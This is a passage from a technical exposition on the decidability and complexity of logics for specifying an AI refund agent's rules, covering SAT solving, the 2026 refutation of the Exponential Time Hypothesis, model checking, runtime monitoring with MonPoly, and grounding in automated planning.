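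An algorithm that confirmed every formula valid over finite domains would thus confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never halts. We can already confirm that a machine halts by running it until it does. Together the two methods would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no proof system can prove exactly the formulas valid over finite domains, as Gödel's does for the formulas valid over all domains. If the designer knows the domain's maximum size in advance, validity can be decided, because there are only finitely many situations to check.

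### Adding time

LTL is decidable and validity in predicate logic is semi-decidable, but a logic that combines the two has neither property. Lisitsa and Potapov, in *Temporal logic with predicate abstraction*, prove this even for a logic without quantifiers over objects. They extend propositional temporal logic with predicates, equality and names that can designate different objects at different steps, such as "the order the agent is working on". They also add an operator that picks out the object a name designates now, so that a formula can refer to the same object at other steps. A designer can use these additions to require, for example, that the agent never return to an order it has left.

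Lisitsa and Potapov's proof again encodes two-counter machines. They picture each name as a pebble that moves from object to object. One pebble moves to a new object at every step, leaving an endless trail. Two more pebbles follow the trail, and the distance between them is the value of the first counter. Moving the front pebble forward one place adds 1, moving the rear pebble forward one place subtracts 1, and the counter is 0 when both are on the same object. Another pair of pebbles serves as the second counter. The description of the machine then entails "always, the machine is not at its stop instruction" exactly when the machine runs forever.

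In the earlier encoding, a formula was valid exactly when a machine halted, and an algorithm can list the machines that halt by running all of them a little at a time. No algorithm can list the machines that never halt, so none can list the valid formulas of this logic. The difference comes from "always", which covers exactly the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on that the machine reaches. Predicate logic can't restrict a domain to these numbers because, by its compactness theorem, any set of formulas true of the natural numbers is also true of some domain with extra objects beyond all of them.

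| Logic | Is the formula valid? | Is it satisfiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic, LTL | decidable | decidable |
| Predicate logic, all domains | semi-decidable | not semi-decidable |
| Predicate logic, finite domains | not semi-decidable | semi-decidable |
| Predicate logic with temporal operators | not semi-decidable | not semi-decidable |

This means that every sound prover for full predicate logic with temporal operators, the language of the refund rule, misses some valid entailments, however long it runs. Even Lisitsa and Potapov's small logic can express practical problems. They use it to specify a protocol in which software agents move between host computers and a message follows its receiver's trail. Every message eventually arrives exactly when a particular formula of the logic is valid. Someone may well find a proof for a given protocol, but no fully automatic method works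 for all of them.

### The price of a guaranteed answer

A decidable question can still take too long to answer. Complexity theorists usually count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length.

Propositional satisfiability belongs to the class NP, which contains the problems where every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The certificate here is a row of the truth table where the formula is true, and finding it may be much harder than checking it. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying all the groups.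 Propositional satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026.

A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in the 1980s that LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable in a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A satisfying trace can be far too long to serve as a short certificate of satisfiability. For example, a formula can treat n propositions as the digits of a binary number and require that number to start at 0 and increase by 1 at every step until it reaches its maximum. The formula's length needs to grow no faster than n², but a satisfying trace has at least 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm can search for such a trace piece by piece without storing all of it, which saves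 memory but not time.

CTL is a branching-time logic in which every temporal operator is paired with "on every possible future" or "on some possible future". A designer can use it to require that, whatever has happened so far, some possible future remains in which the agent hands the case to a human. Its satisfiability problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input's length, and the complete ones are the hardest of these. They provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whatever the answer to P versus NP. Satisfiability is harder still for CTL*, which Rao and Georgeff extended in 1991, and takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This ranking applies only to satisfiability, since model checking is easier for CTL than for LTL.

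### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many researchers assumed that propositional satisfiability takes exponential time too. They usually stated the assumption for 3-SAT, where the formula is a conjunction of clauses, each joining at most three propositions or negated propositions with "or". The refund rule is one such clause, ¬refund ∨ approved. A program can turn any propositional formula into this form by adding new propositions, and the new formula's length grows only in proportion to the original's.

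The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of propositions. Algorithms can still be much faster than a truth table under this hypothesis. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, ignoring a factor for the formula's length. For sixty propositions at a billion steps a second, that reduces the 36 years to about an hour, though the time still grows exponentially with the number of propositions.

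On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within a day. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both proofs have versions in Lean. Simpler proofs followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

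Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 to the power of

n · (log log n) / √(log n)

times a constant. The fraction that multiplies n tends to zero as n grows, and this refutes the hypothesis, but it does so extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, it is still 0.97 for a million propositions.

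The actual constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the choices in OpenAI's paper that the version of the algorithm that achieves the stated bound is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large.

Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) examined how large a formula must be before the algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones, and improved the algorithm to reduce that size. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, it fell from about 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that, in a simplified cost model, no algorithm built on the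 same kind of grid can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. A usable version would therefore need a new idea rather than better constants.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that the new running time is consistent with an older hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for some constant ε > 0. They show that many results that depended on the refuted hypothesis still hold under the older one, with a slightly smaller exponent. The lower bound for CTL depends on neither hypothesis. As for practice, Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the method that SAT solvers already use.

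### How SAT solvers work

That method is conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver guesses a truth value for one proposition, works out which other values the clauses now force, and guesses again. When two clauses force opposite values, it works out which guesses led to the conflict, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and jumps back. Suppose two departments of the shop have written incompatible rules about refunding an order whose supplier has closed down. One requires the money to come from a reserve fund and the other forbids it:

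- ¬refund_A ∨ ¬closed_A ∨ reserve_A
- ¬refund_A ∨ ¬closed_A ∨ ¬reserve_A

Say the solver guesses that *closed_A* is true, then guesses 300 values that concern other orders, then guesses that *refund_A* is true. The first clause now forces *reserve_A* to be true and the second forces it to be false. Only the guesses about *closed_A* and *refund_A* caused this conflict, so the solver adds the clause ¬refund_A ∨ ¬closed_A. It then jumps back past the 300 irrelevant guesses to *closed_A*, where the new clause forces *refund_A* to be false. A solver that didn't learn clauses could run into the same conflict repeatedly, with different values for the other orders.

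CDCL solvers often handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of propositions, far too many for a truth table. Vanhove (2024) attributes this to structure common in such formulas. In a specification, for instance, most rules concern only a few propositions, so a conflict often has a small cause, and the solver can learn a short clause that rules out an enormous number of rows of the truth table at once. Theorists don't yet fully understand which kinds of structure make a formula easy to solve.

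Some small formulas are still too hard for these solvers. The University of Washington's *CDCL* lecture uses the pigeonhole problem as its example. In the shop's terms, eleven orders each need their own courier and there are only ten couriers, which is obviously impossible. CDCL learns each clause by combining existing ones with a rule called resolution, as in the reserve-fund example. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest resolution proof for the pigeonhole problem grows exponentially with the number of couriers, so better guessing can't avoid this growth. A solver that can add up inequalities has a short proof available because it can compare eleven with ten.

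## Proving, model checking and monitoring

Consistency and entailment are questions about every possible trace, which is why they are so hard in predicate logic. A shop that runs a refund agent also has questions about one system, or about one day's log. There are four tasks to keep apart:

- consistency and entailment: can any trace satisfy all the shop's rules together, and does one rule entail another?
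- model checking: does every run of this particular system obey the refund rule?
- trace checking, called runtime monitoring when it happens while the agent runs: does this particular run obey it?
- synthesis: could any agent obey the rule, whatever the customers and managers do?

Proving and monitoring are undecidable for predicate logic, but trace checking is decidable. Whether model checking is decidable depends more on the system than on the logic.

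### Checking one trace

A satisfiability test has to consider a class of models, while a model checker is given a single model and a formula. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) calls the second problem "computationally and conceptually simpler" for this reason. The difference is large in predicate logic. Given a finite domain and a table for each predicate, an algorithm can evaluate any formula by trying every object for every variable, and it always halts. The same method works for a finite trace over a finite domain, with the steps treated as extra objects.

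The number of checks grows with the number of nested quantifiers in the formula. In a shop with 1,000 orders, a rule about each order takes 1,000 checks, a rule that compares pairs of orders takes a million, and a rule about triples takes a billion. Even with only two objects, one standing for "true" and the other for "false", sixty nested quantifiers give 2⁶⁰ combinations. Moshe Vardi showed in 1982 that evaluating first-order formulas in finite structures is PSPACE-complete when the formula is part of the input, but takes only polynomial time for any fixed formula. The polynomial-time result matters more to a shop that writes a short rule once and checks it against a growing log.

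An algorithm can check a trace against an LTL formula by starting at the last step and working backwards, noting which parts of the formula are true at each step. This takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the length of the trace. Nicolas Markey and Philippe Schnoebelen studied this problem in 2003 for LTL and several of its extensions.

### Checking a whole system

A model checker takes a description of a system's states and possible moves and looks for a run that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample, for instance "the customer complains twice, then the agent refunds B without approval". Sistla and Clarke proved that this task is also PSPACE-complete for LTL. The difficulty comes from long formulas, since for a fixed formula the time grows only in proportion to the number of states.

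If the states of a finite system share a finite domain, the designer can use predicate logic as well. Replacing each quantifier with one copy of its formula per object produces an LTL formula, though it may be exponentially longer. Checking the system may then need exponential space, but it always ends with an answer.

Model checking even a propositional formula can be undecidable when the system has infinitely many states. A two-counter machine is such a system, and checking the single-proposition formula "always, the machine is not at its stop instruction" amounts to solving the halting problem.

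A finite description can also define an infinite system. *Model-checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* (2012) considers finite-state systems whose agents remember everything they have observed. Such an agent's knowledge depends on the whole history of the run, and the number of histories is unlimited. Model checking is undecidable here because the language, though propositional, can express common knowledge.

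Beliefs and intentions can make model checking harder even without perfect recall. Adding operators for them to CTL* doesn't change the complexity class, but La Torre and Parlato found that adding them to the simpler CTL raises the complexity from polynomial time to PSPACE-complete. Their algorithm follows all the agent's possible worlds in parallel, so its running time is exponential in the number of worlds. An earlier polynomial-time algorithm by Rao and Georgeff allowed only finitely many time points in each world, which excludes agents that run indefinitely.

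### Asking whether any agent could comply

An agent can't always guarantee that it will follow a set of rules, even if the rules are consistent. Suppose the shop combines the refund rule with "eventually refund(A)". A trace where a manager approves A and the agent then pays satisfies both. But the agent doesn't control the manager, and if the manager never approves A, the agent must break one of the rules. The shop could instead require the agent to eventually refund every order that a manager approves, which the agent can do by paying after each approval.

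Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that deciding whether an agent can guarantee an LTL formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For predicate logic the question is undecidable, because it includes satisfiability as a special case. If the agent controls everything in the trace, it can comply exactly when some trace satisfies the rules. Nobody builds a language-model agent by synthesis, but a proof that the rules can't be guaranteed would still be useful to the shop, because it would apply to every agent, however capable.

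| Task | LTL | Predicate logic with temporal operators |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, entailment | Sistla and Clarke: PSPACE-complete | Church, Turing: undecidable |
| Model checking, finite system and domain | Sistla and Clarke: PSPACE-complete | Sistla and Clarke's method with the quantifiers written out: exponential space is enough |
| Checking a finite trace, finite domain | Markey and Schnoebelen: polynomial time | Vardi: PSPACE-complete, polynomial time for a fixed formula |
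| Synthesis | Pnueli and Rosner: 2EXPTIME-complete | Church, Turing: undecidable, since it includes consistency |

### Halpern and Vardi's case for model checking

In their manifesto *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving*, Halpern and Vardi (1991) started from the gap between the first two rows and argued that researchers who reason about what agents know should rely less on proof and more on models. Their argument has four premises.

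Theorem proving was the standard approach in artificial intelligence at the time. A designer represented an agent's knowledge as a list of formulas, and the agent counted as knowing whatever was provable from the list. To verify a system, the designer described it with a set of formulas and proved that the specification followed from them.

The second premise is that finding such proofs is too hard. The problem is undecidable in predicate logic and takes a lot of computation in most propositional logics of knowledge. Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, report that verification by theorem proving attracted little interest in this field, partly because of the complexity of the logics.

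Third, a designer can often describe the agent's situation with a model instead. The model contains the system's possible states and specifies which of them each agent can't tell apart. These states play the same role for knowledge as possible worlds do for belief.

The fourth premise is that evaluating a formula in a given model takes little computation. For the standard propositional logics of knowledge, it takes polynomial time. Halpern and Vardi concluded that model checking was a better tool than theorem proving.

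Lomuscio and Penczek illustrate this with a puzzle. Three cryptographers have dined together, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid. They want to know whether it was the agency, without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they see landed the same or different, and a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid.

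The coins can fall in eight ways and there are four possible payers, so the model starts from 32 situations. Suppose the number is odd and the first cryptographer didn't pay. Exactly two situations fit everything this cryptographer has seen and heard, one in which the second cryptographer paid and one in which the third did. By examining these two cases, the checker establishes that the first cryptographer knows that one of the others paid but not which.

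The second half of that result would be awkward to prove with a theorem prover, because a list of what the first cryptographer knows doesn't entail that they are ignorant of anything else. The designer would also have to state that the list is complete, whereas a model determines from the start what each agent does and doesn't know.

### Where the model comes from

The fourth premise measures computational effort by the size of the model, but someone has to build that model first. Lomuscio and Penczek point out that engineers can't realistically list the states one by one, so they write a short program that generates them. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the program, and forty yes-or-no variables allow about a trillion states. Uncertainty has the same effect, since an agent that is unsure about n independent facts may need 2ⁿ states, whereas a list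 of formulas can leave those facts out.

Models also have to change when agents learn something. Halpern and Vardi proposed refining a model as knowledge evolves, but *An algorithmic approach to knowledge evolution* (1999) argues that this proposal has problems.

The model may also be wrong. If it treats every approval as permanent, but managers in the real shop can withdraw approvals, a successful check does not cover refunds after a withdrawal. Theorem proving has a similar problem, because the formulas that describe the system may be false. But a proof depends only on the assumptions it uses, and it applies to every system that meets them, however many orders the shop has. A model fixes many details irrelevant to the rule, and changing any of them may require another check.

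Halpern and Vardi's argument is convincing where the system is finite and someone has described it accurately. By the end of the 1990s, researchers were applying model checking to systems of several agents, as Halpern and Vardi had suggested. But their argument is little help to a designer who has a set of rules but no system yet. Pnueli's *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification* described a growing feeling that only a combination of proof and model checking would be enough for large systems. In the shop, for example, a designer might prove that the agent's treatment of one order never depends on another, and then model check a system with a single order.

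### A monitor for the refund rule

Monitoring requires only a record of what the agent does, not a model of the agent. For the refund rule, the monitor keeps a table of approved orders. At each step it adds any new approvals and then looks up every order the agent is refunding. Refunding an order that isn't in the table violates the rule.

The same method works for the stricter rule that each refund needs an approval since the last refund of that order. The monitor then looks up the refund in the table from the previous step, deletes the order's row, and adds any new approvals. Here is the state of each table after each step of a short run:

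| Step | Event | Approved so far | Approved since last refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved(A) | A | A |
| 2 | refund(B) | A | A |
| 3 | refund(A) | A | empty |
| 4 | refund(A) | A | empty |

Both monitors report order B at step 2. Only the second reports the repeated refund of A at step 4.

A monitor for the propositional refund rule needs one bit of memory, to record whether there has been any approval yet. Any monitor for the predicate rule needs at least n bits for n orders. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of approved orders, and for any two different sets, some refund is allowed after one and forbidden after the other. A monitor that was in the same state after both would give the wrong verdict in one case, so it needs a different state for each set.

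*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) gives a general algorithm for monitoring properties written in metric first-order temporal logic. This is predicate logic with temporal operators that can carry time limits, such as "once in the last 30 days". One version of the algorithm stores its intermediate results as automata, which can represent infinite relations and so permit unrestricted negation and quantifiers. Another version stores them as finite tables, which a relational database can process. The monitor discards data it no longer needs. For instance, if approvals expire after 30 days, it can delete older rows.

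The tool MonPoly implements the version with finite tables. As Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain, it starts from the negation of the rule, which for refunds is

refund(o) ∧ ¬ once approved(o)

and evaluates this from the inside out, with a table for each part. The rows left at the end are the violations, so the shop learns which order was at fault. In the worst case the memory grows polynomially with the log. In a study with Google, researchers divided logs of more than 26 billion events into slices and ran MonPoly on each slice separately. A shop could divide its log by order number, because the refund rule never compares two orders.

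MonPoly can also add up amounts, which the refund rule so far has not included. One example limits each customer's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and $6,000 on day 30, and the monitor reports a total of $12,000. The formula has to label each withdrawal with its position in the log. Without the labels, the two withdrawals would be identical rows in a set, so the set would keep only one and the total would be $6,000.

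The choice of variable matters as much here as in the two-step trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses MonPoly to check recorded runs against general rules such as "no destructive action without earlier approval". In the paper's worked example, the variable in this rule stands for a whole chain of tool calls. One approval therefore covers every later deletion in the chain, much as in the propositional refund rule.

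### Formulas that a monitor can handle

With finite tables, the monitor can't evaluate every formula. For example, ¬approved(o) is true of every possible order number outside the table, and there are infinitely many. The monitor can evaluate refund(o) ∧ ¬approved(o), however, by starting from the finite list of refunds and removing the approved ones. Database researchers call a formula "safe-range" if its form guarantees that every variable gets its values from some finite table. MonPoly checks that a formula meets a similar restriction before it starts monitoring, and reports the part that fails.

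Basin and colleagues give the example of a policy that a manager must approve each published report within six days. They first write

∀m (publish(r) → eventually within 6 days approve(m, r))

and MonPoly can't monitor it, because a report that nobody approves yields a violation for every possible value of m. They then write the violation by hand as

publish(r) ∧ ¬ eventually within 6 days ∃m approve(m, r)

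which produces one row per unapproved report. The second formula is not simply the negation of the first, however. Taken literally, the first requires every manager to approve the report, and only the second matches the policy. In this case the tool rejected a formula that was also wrong, but a formula with the wrong quantifier can just as easily be safe-range.

### Obligations without a deadline

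Suppose the shop requires the agent to refund every approved order eventually. However long a customer has waited, the agent might still pay tomorrow, so no finite part of a run can prove that the agent has broken the rule. A finite part can't prove that the agent will always follow the rule either, because a manager may approve another order that the agent never refunds. The same problem arises in LTL, so quantifiers are not the cause.

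The monitor MonPoly accepts future operators only if they have a time limit. If the agent must pay within seven days, the monitor waits until the seven days are over before giving a verdict. Past operators need no limit, because the monitor has already processed everything they refer to.

A run that ends is easier to check. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) distinguishes between evaluating a formula on a finite trace and asking whether it is true in some or all infinite continuations of that trace. If the trace is complete, "eventually always φ" means that φ is true at the last step. The shop can decide at closing time whether the agent has paid every approved order if nothing more will happen. By default, MonPoly treats the end of a log as the end of the run.

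### Rules that conflict

Monitoring can't reveal in advance that the shop's rules conflict. Consider again the three incompatible requirements: the refund rule, a refund for order A (now within seven days), and the ban on approving orders from A's supplier. MonPoly can monitor all three, but it reports nothing on the first day. It later reports a refund without approval if the agent pays, or a missed deadline after a week if the agent waits. Either report looks like a mistake by the agent, although no agent could have complied unless a manager broke the third rule. If the shop rarely sells that supplier's goods, the conflict may go unnoticed for years.

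Kamath and colleagues' tool is designed to catch this sort of problem earlier by testing, before each call, whether the run can still continue without violating the specification. But that test is a satisfiability question, and no algorithm can always answer it for unrestricted predicate logic with temporal operators.

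## Replacing the domain with a finite one

Undecidability would matter less if designers could do without predicate logic. Any real agent deals with finitely many orders, cards and customers in its lifetime, and over a fixed finite domain quantifiers only make formulas shorter. A designer could therefore write out every case in propositional logic and give the result to a SAT solver or a model checker. Whether this works depends on how many objects there are and whether that number is known in advance.

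### Grounding the refund rule

Grounding means replacing a quantified formula with one copy for each object in a finite domain, as in the earlier example with orders A and B. If the shop has a third order, C, a conjunction of three copies replaces "for all o" in the refund rule:

always ((refund(A) → once approved(A)) ∧ (refund(B) → once approved(B)) ∧ (refund(C) → once approved(C)))

No variable remains, so *refund(A)* is either true or false at each step. The designer can rename it *refund_A* and treat it as an atomic proposition. Doing the same for the other five atoms gives an LTL formula with six propositions. "There exists" becomes a disjunction. For example, if the managers are Ines and Omar, ∃m approved_by(m, A) becomes *approved_by_Ines_A* ∨ *approved_by_Omar_A*. The temporal operators do not change.

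Each further variable multiplies the number of copies by the number of objects, so a rule with k variables over n objects gives n^k copies. Suppose the shop also requires the agent to send a refund only to the card that paid for the order:

always, for all o and all c, (refund_to(o, c) → paid_with(o, c))

With 10,000 orders and 10,000 cards, this rule has 100 million copies. A third variable with 10,000 values would make that a trillion.

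Descriptions of what an agent can do grow in the same way. Occhipinti Liberman, Achen and Rendsvig (2019), in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning*, give the example of stacking blocks. One first-order action, "put block X on block Y", covers every pair of blocks, whereas a propositional description needs n² − n separate actions for n blocks, or 9,900 for a hundred.

### Does a plan exist?

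The best evidence on grounding comes from automated planning, where programs usually start from a first-order description and most ground it. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal, and actions with preconditions and effects. In the shop, the action *approve(o)* makes *approved(o)* true, and *pay(o)* requires *approved(o)* and makes *refunded(o)* true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. If the goal is to break one of the shop's rules, a plan is a counterexample, and if no plan exists, no sequence of actions can break the rule.

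Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for propositional STRIPS, a simple planning language. According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026), the proof encodes a Turing machine in the actions. Bylander conjectured that the problem would be easier if each action had one effect and a limited number of preconditions. Later work refuted this by showing that the problem is still PSPACE-complete when actions have one effect and two preconditions.

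Kutluhan Erol, Dana Nau and V. S. Subrahmanian proved in 1995 that plan existence is EXPSPACE-complete for first-order actions without function symbols, so deciding whether a plan exists can take exponential memory. The increase comes from predicates with many places. With two objects, a predicate with forty places has 2⁴⁰ instances, about a trillion, and a planner may have to keep track of them all. If the actions and predicates are fixed and only the number of objects grows, the grounded problem grows only polynomially, and polynomial memory is again enough. This is usually true of a shop, which gets new orders far more often than new kinds of action.

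With function symbols, plan existence is undecidable. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) points out that the number of states can then be infinite. The function *next(x)* is enough to encode a two-counter machine as a planning problem. The instruction "add 1 to the first counter and go to instruction 2" becomes an action that requires *at_1(x, y)*, deletes it and adds *at_2(next(x), y)*. A plan to reach the stop instruction exists exactly when the machine halts. Trying all plans in order of length will find one if it exists, so the problem is still semi-decidable.

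In practice, planners do much better than these results suggest. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports Bylander's explanation that successful planners rely on analysis and algorithms suited to the particular domain.

### Planning as satisfiability

In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed using SAT solvers to find plans. Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, describe the idea that most later systems share. For each length ℓ, the planner generates a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when there is a plan with at most ℓ actions. It has a separate proposition for each fact and each action at each time. Here are the relevant parts for order A and ℓ = 1, with the time as a superscript:

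| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Initial state | ¬approved_A⁰ ∧ ¬refunded_A⁰ |
| Precondition | pay_A⁰ → approved_A⁰ |
| Effect | pay_A⁰ → refunded_A¹ |
| No change without a cause | ¬refunded_A⁰ ∧ refunded_A¹ → pay_A⁰ |
| Goal | refunded_A¹ |

These are unsatisfiable together because the goal requires a payment at time 0, and the payment requires an approval that the initial state rules out. For ℓ = 2 the formula is satisfiable because a manager can approve the refund at time 0 and the agent can pay at time 1. The solver returns the propositions that are true, which give the plan.

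An unsatisfiable formula rules out only plans of up to ℓ actions. The planner can stop after checking plans of up to 2^f − 1 actions, where f is the number of facts, because f facts allow 2^f states and a shortest plan never visits a state twice. This limit is 63 actions for six facts, but about 10¹⁸ for sixty. Plan existence can be PSPACE-complete even though satisfiability is only NP-complete, because the formula may have to be exponentially long. The method is therefore better at finding a violation than at proving that there is none.

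### Planners that ground and planners that don't

A planner needn't create every copy of an action. Suppose refunding order o to card c requires *paid_with(o, c)*, which no action can change, and each order has one card. Then only 10,000 of the 100 million pairs can meet the requirement, and the planner can drop the rest. "Lifted" planners keep the first-order description and create copies only during the search, as needed.

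In *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation*, Drexler, Joergensen and Seipp (2026) compared their own lifted planner, Tyr, with an older lifted planner and with Fast Downward, which grounds each task. All three planners used the same search method and heuristic, with ten minutes and 16 GiB of memory per task.

| Planner | Grounds first | Ordinary tasks solved, of 990 | Hard-to-ground tasks solved, of 902 |
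|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | yes | 622 | 605 |
| Powerlifted | no | 487 | 679 |
| Tyr, eight cores | no | 506 | 781 |

Tyr solved 751 of the hard-to-ground tasks on a single core, so its lead on them doesn't depend on the extra cores. On the large logistics tasks that every planner solved, Fast Downward took 207 seconds on average, while the lifted planners took two to four seconds. But grounding did well on some tasks from the hard-to-ground set. Fast Downward solved all 312 genome-editing tasks, and neither lifted planner solved them all.

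Lifted planners use smaller descriptions, but they repeatedly work out the same kinds of instances during the search. Tyr took six seconds or more to solve 315 tasks, and on 270 of them it spent at least half its running time on this work. Avoiding grounding doesn't always save memory. *MinePlanner* (2023), a benchmark of building tasks in Minecraft, was hard to ground, but Powerlifted used up 250 GB of memory on even the easy versions and solved none.

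The number of variables often matters more than the number of objects. *Classical Planning as QBF without Grounding* (2021) reports tasks where actions had more than 17 parameters, which made the grounded formulas too big. With 18 parameters, 10 objects give 10¹⁸ copies of an action. The paper also reports that most benchmarks from planning competitions are easy to ground. The refund rule is easy too because it has one variable, so 10,000 orders give only 10,000 copies.

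Filipe and Behnke tried a compromise that keeps the actions lifted and grounds only part of the state description. It exploits facts of which at most one can be true at a time. For example, if an agent works on one of 10,000 orders at a time, a naive grounding needs 10,000 propositions of the form "the agent is working on order i", but 14 propositions can encode the order's number in binary. When the task was to find a shortest plan, their best version solved 463 of 882 hard-to-ground tasks, against 427 for a fully lifted SAT encoding and 298 for a version that grounded every fact. When any plan would do, Powerlifted solved 742, more than either SAT approach. No one method is always best, but a designer can write rules in predicate logic and leave the choice of propositional encoding to a program.

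### A fault that appears with the fourth order

Grounding also requires a fixed list of objects. A shop that grounds its rules for 10,000 orders must ground them again for the next order. Model checking all the orders together may also be infeasible, since even one yes-or-no fact per order allows 2^10,000 states.

Designers therefore often check a much smaller domain. Daniel Jackson, who created the specification language Alloy, defended this practice with the "small scope hypothesis" that most faults show up in some case with only a few objects. An Alloy user writes a specification in a first-order language and sets a maximum number of objects of each kind. The tool then uses a SAT solver to look for a counterexample within those limits.

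The hypothesis is plausible for many mistakes. An agent that ignores which order a manager approved can break the refund rule when there are only two orders. But the hypothesis is a claim about the mistakes programmers tend to make, and exceptions are easy to construct.

Suppose the refund agent's software has three slots for approvals and stores the approval for order i in slot i mod 3. Orders 1, 2 and 3 each have their own slot, so the agent obeys the rule in every possible run with only these orders. Order 4 shares a slot with order 1. If a manager approves order 1 and the customer for order 4 asks for a refund, the agent finds order 1's approval in the slot and pays.

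An exhaustive check with three orders misses the fault, which a check with four finds in two steps. However many orders the designer checks, software with that many slots has a fault that appears only with one more. Real software is more likely to have 1,024 slots than three, and a small check would miss a fault that needs 1,025 orders. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also rules out a general method for computing a safe number of objects from the specification.

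### When a finite domain is exactly enough

For some systems there is a provably safe number, even if infinitely many objects pass through. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, study agents whose states are databases. Their specifications are in a branching-time logic with quantifiers and operators for knowledge. Model checking is undecidable for these systems in general, because they can simulate a Turing machine, but it is decidable if the system meets two conditions:

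- It is *bounded*: for some number b, no reachable state contains more than b distinct objects.
- It is *uniform*: apart from a finite set of named constants, what can happen next depends only on how the objects are related, not on which objects they are. If we replace order 17 with an otherwise absent order 18 throughout a possible step, the result is also a possible step.

A shop can be bounded and still take a million orders over the years, provided it deletes each order from the database when the case is closed. Let c be the number of constants, v the number of variables in the formula, and p the sum, over all the agents, of the largest number of parameters in any of that agent's actions. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that the formula is true of the original system exactly when it is true of a suitable finite version whose domain has at least

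2b + c + max(v, p)

objects. Say the shop's database never contains more than 100 objects, there are no constants, and the formula has one variable. The theorem treats the environment as another agent. If the refund agent and the environment have actions with up to two parameters, and the manager's have one, then p is 5 and 205 objects are enough.

The bound b counts twice because one step can replace every object in the database, and the finite version must distinguish the old objects from the new. The other terms provide names for the constants, the actions' parameters and the objects that the formula's variables refer to. Once an order has left the database and no variable refers to it, a new order can reuse its name.

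Reusing names is safe only if the system is uniform. Belardinelli and colleagues give the example of a counter whose state contains one number, which goes up by 1 at every step. The counter is bounded, with b = 1, and a number that leaves its state never returns. This second property fails in a finite version that alternates between 0 and 1. The counter isn't uniform, because its next state depends on which number comes after the current one.

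A designer can therefore do without predicate logic for some shops, but needs a theorem about first-order systems to justify this. The finite version can also be enormous. Among 100 objects there are 10,000 ordered pairs, so a single two-place predicate allows up to 2^10,000 different tables. Model checking the finite version is EXPSPACE-complete.

### The bounded situation calculus

In *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015) obtain a similar result for the situation calculus, a mainly first-order language for reasoning about actions. A situation is a history of actions. Axioms describe when each action is possible and how it changes the predicates. A theory is bounded by b if, in every situation the agents can reach, each changing predicate is true of fewer than b objects or combinations of objects.

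The main example is a warehouse with k storage locations and a shipping dock. An item can arrive only if the dock is empty, and a robot can move an item only to a free location. The warehouse never holds more than k + 1 items, though infinitely many may pass through it. In this theory the warehouse can always be emptied eventually. A given storage location can't always be cleared in one step, because every other location may be full, but it can be cleared in two, by shipping the item at the dock and then moving the other item there.

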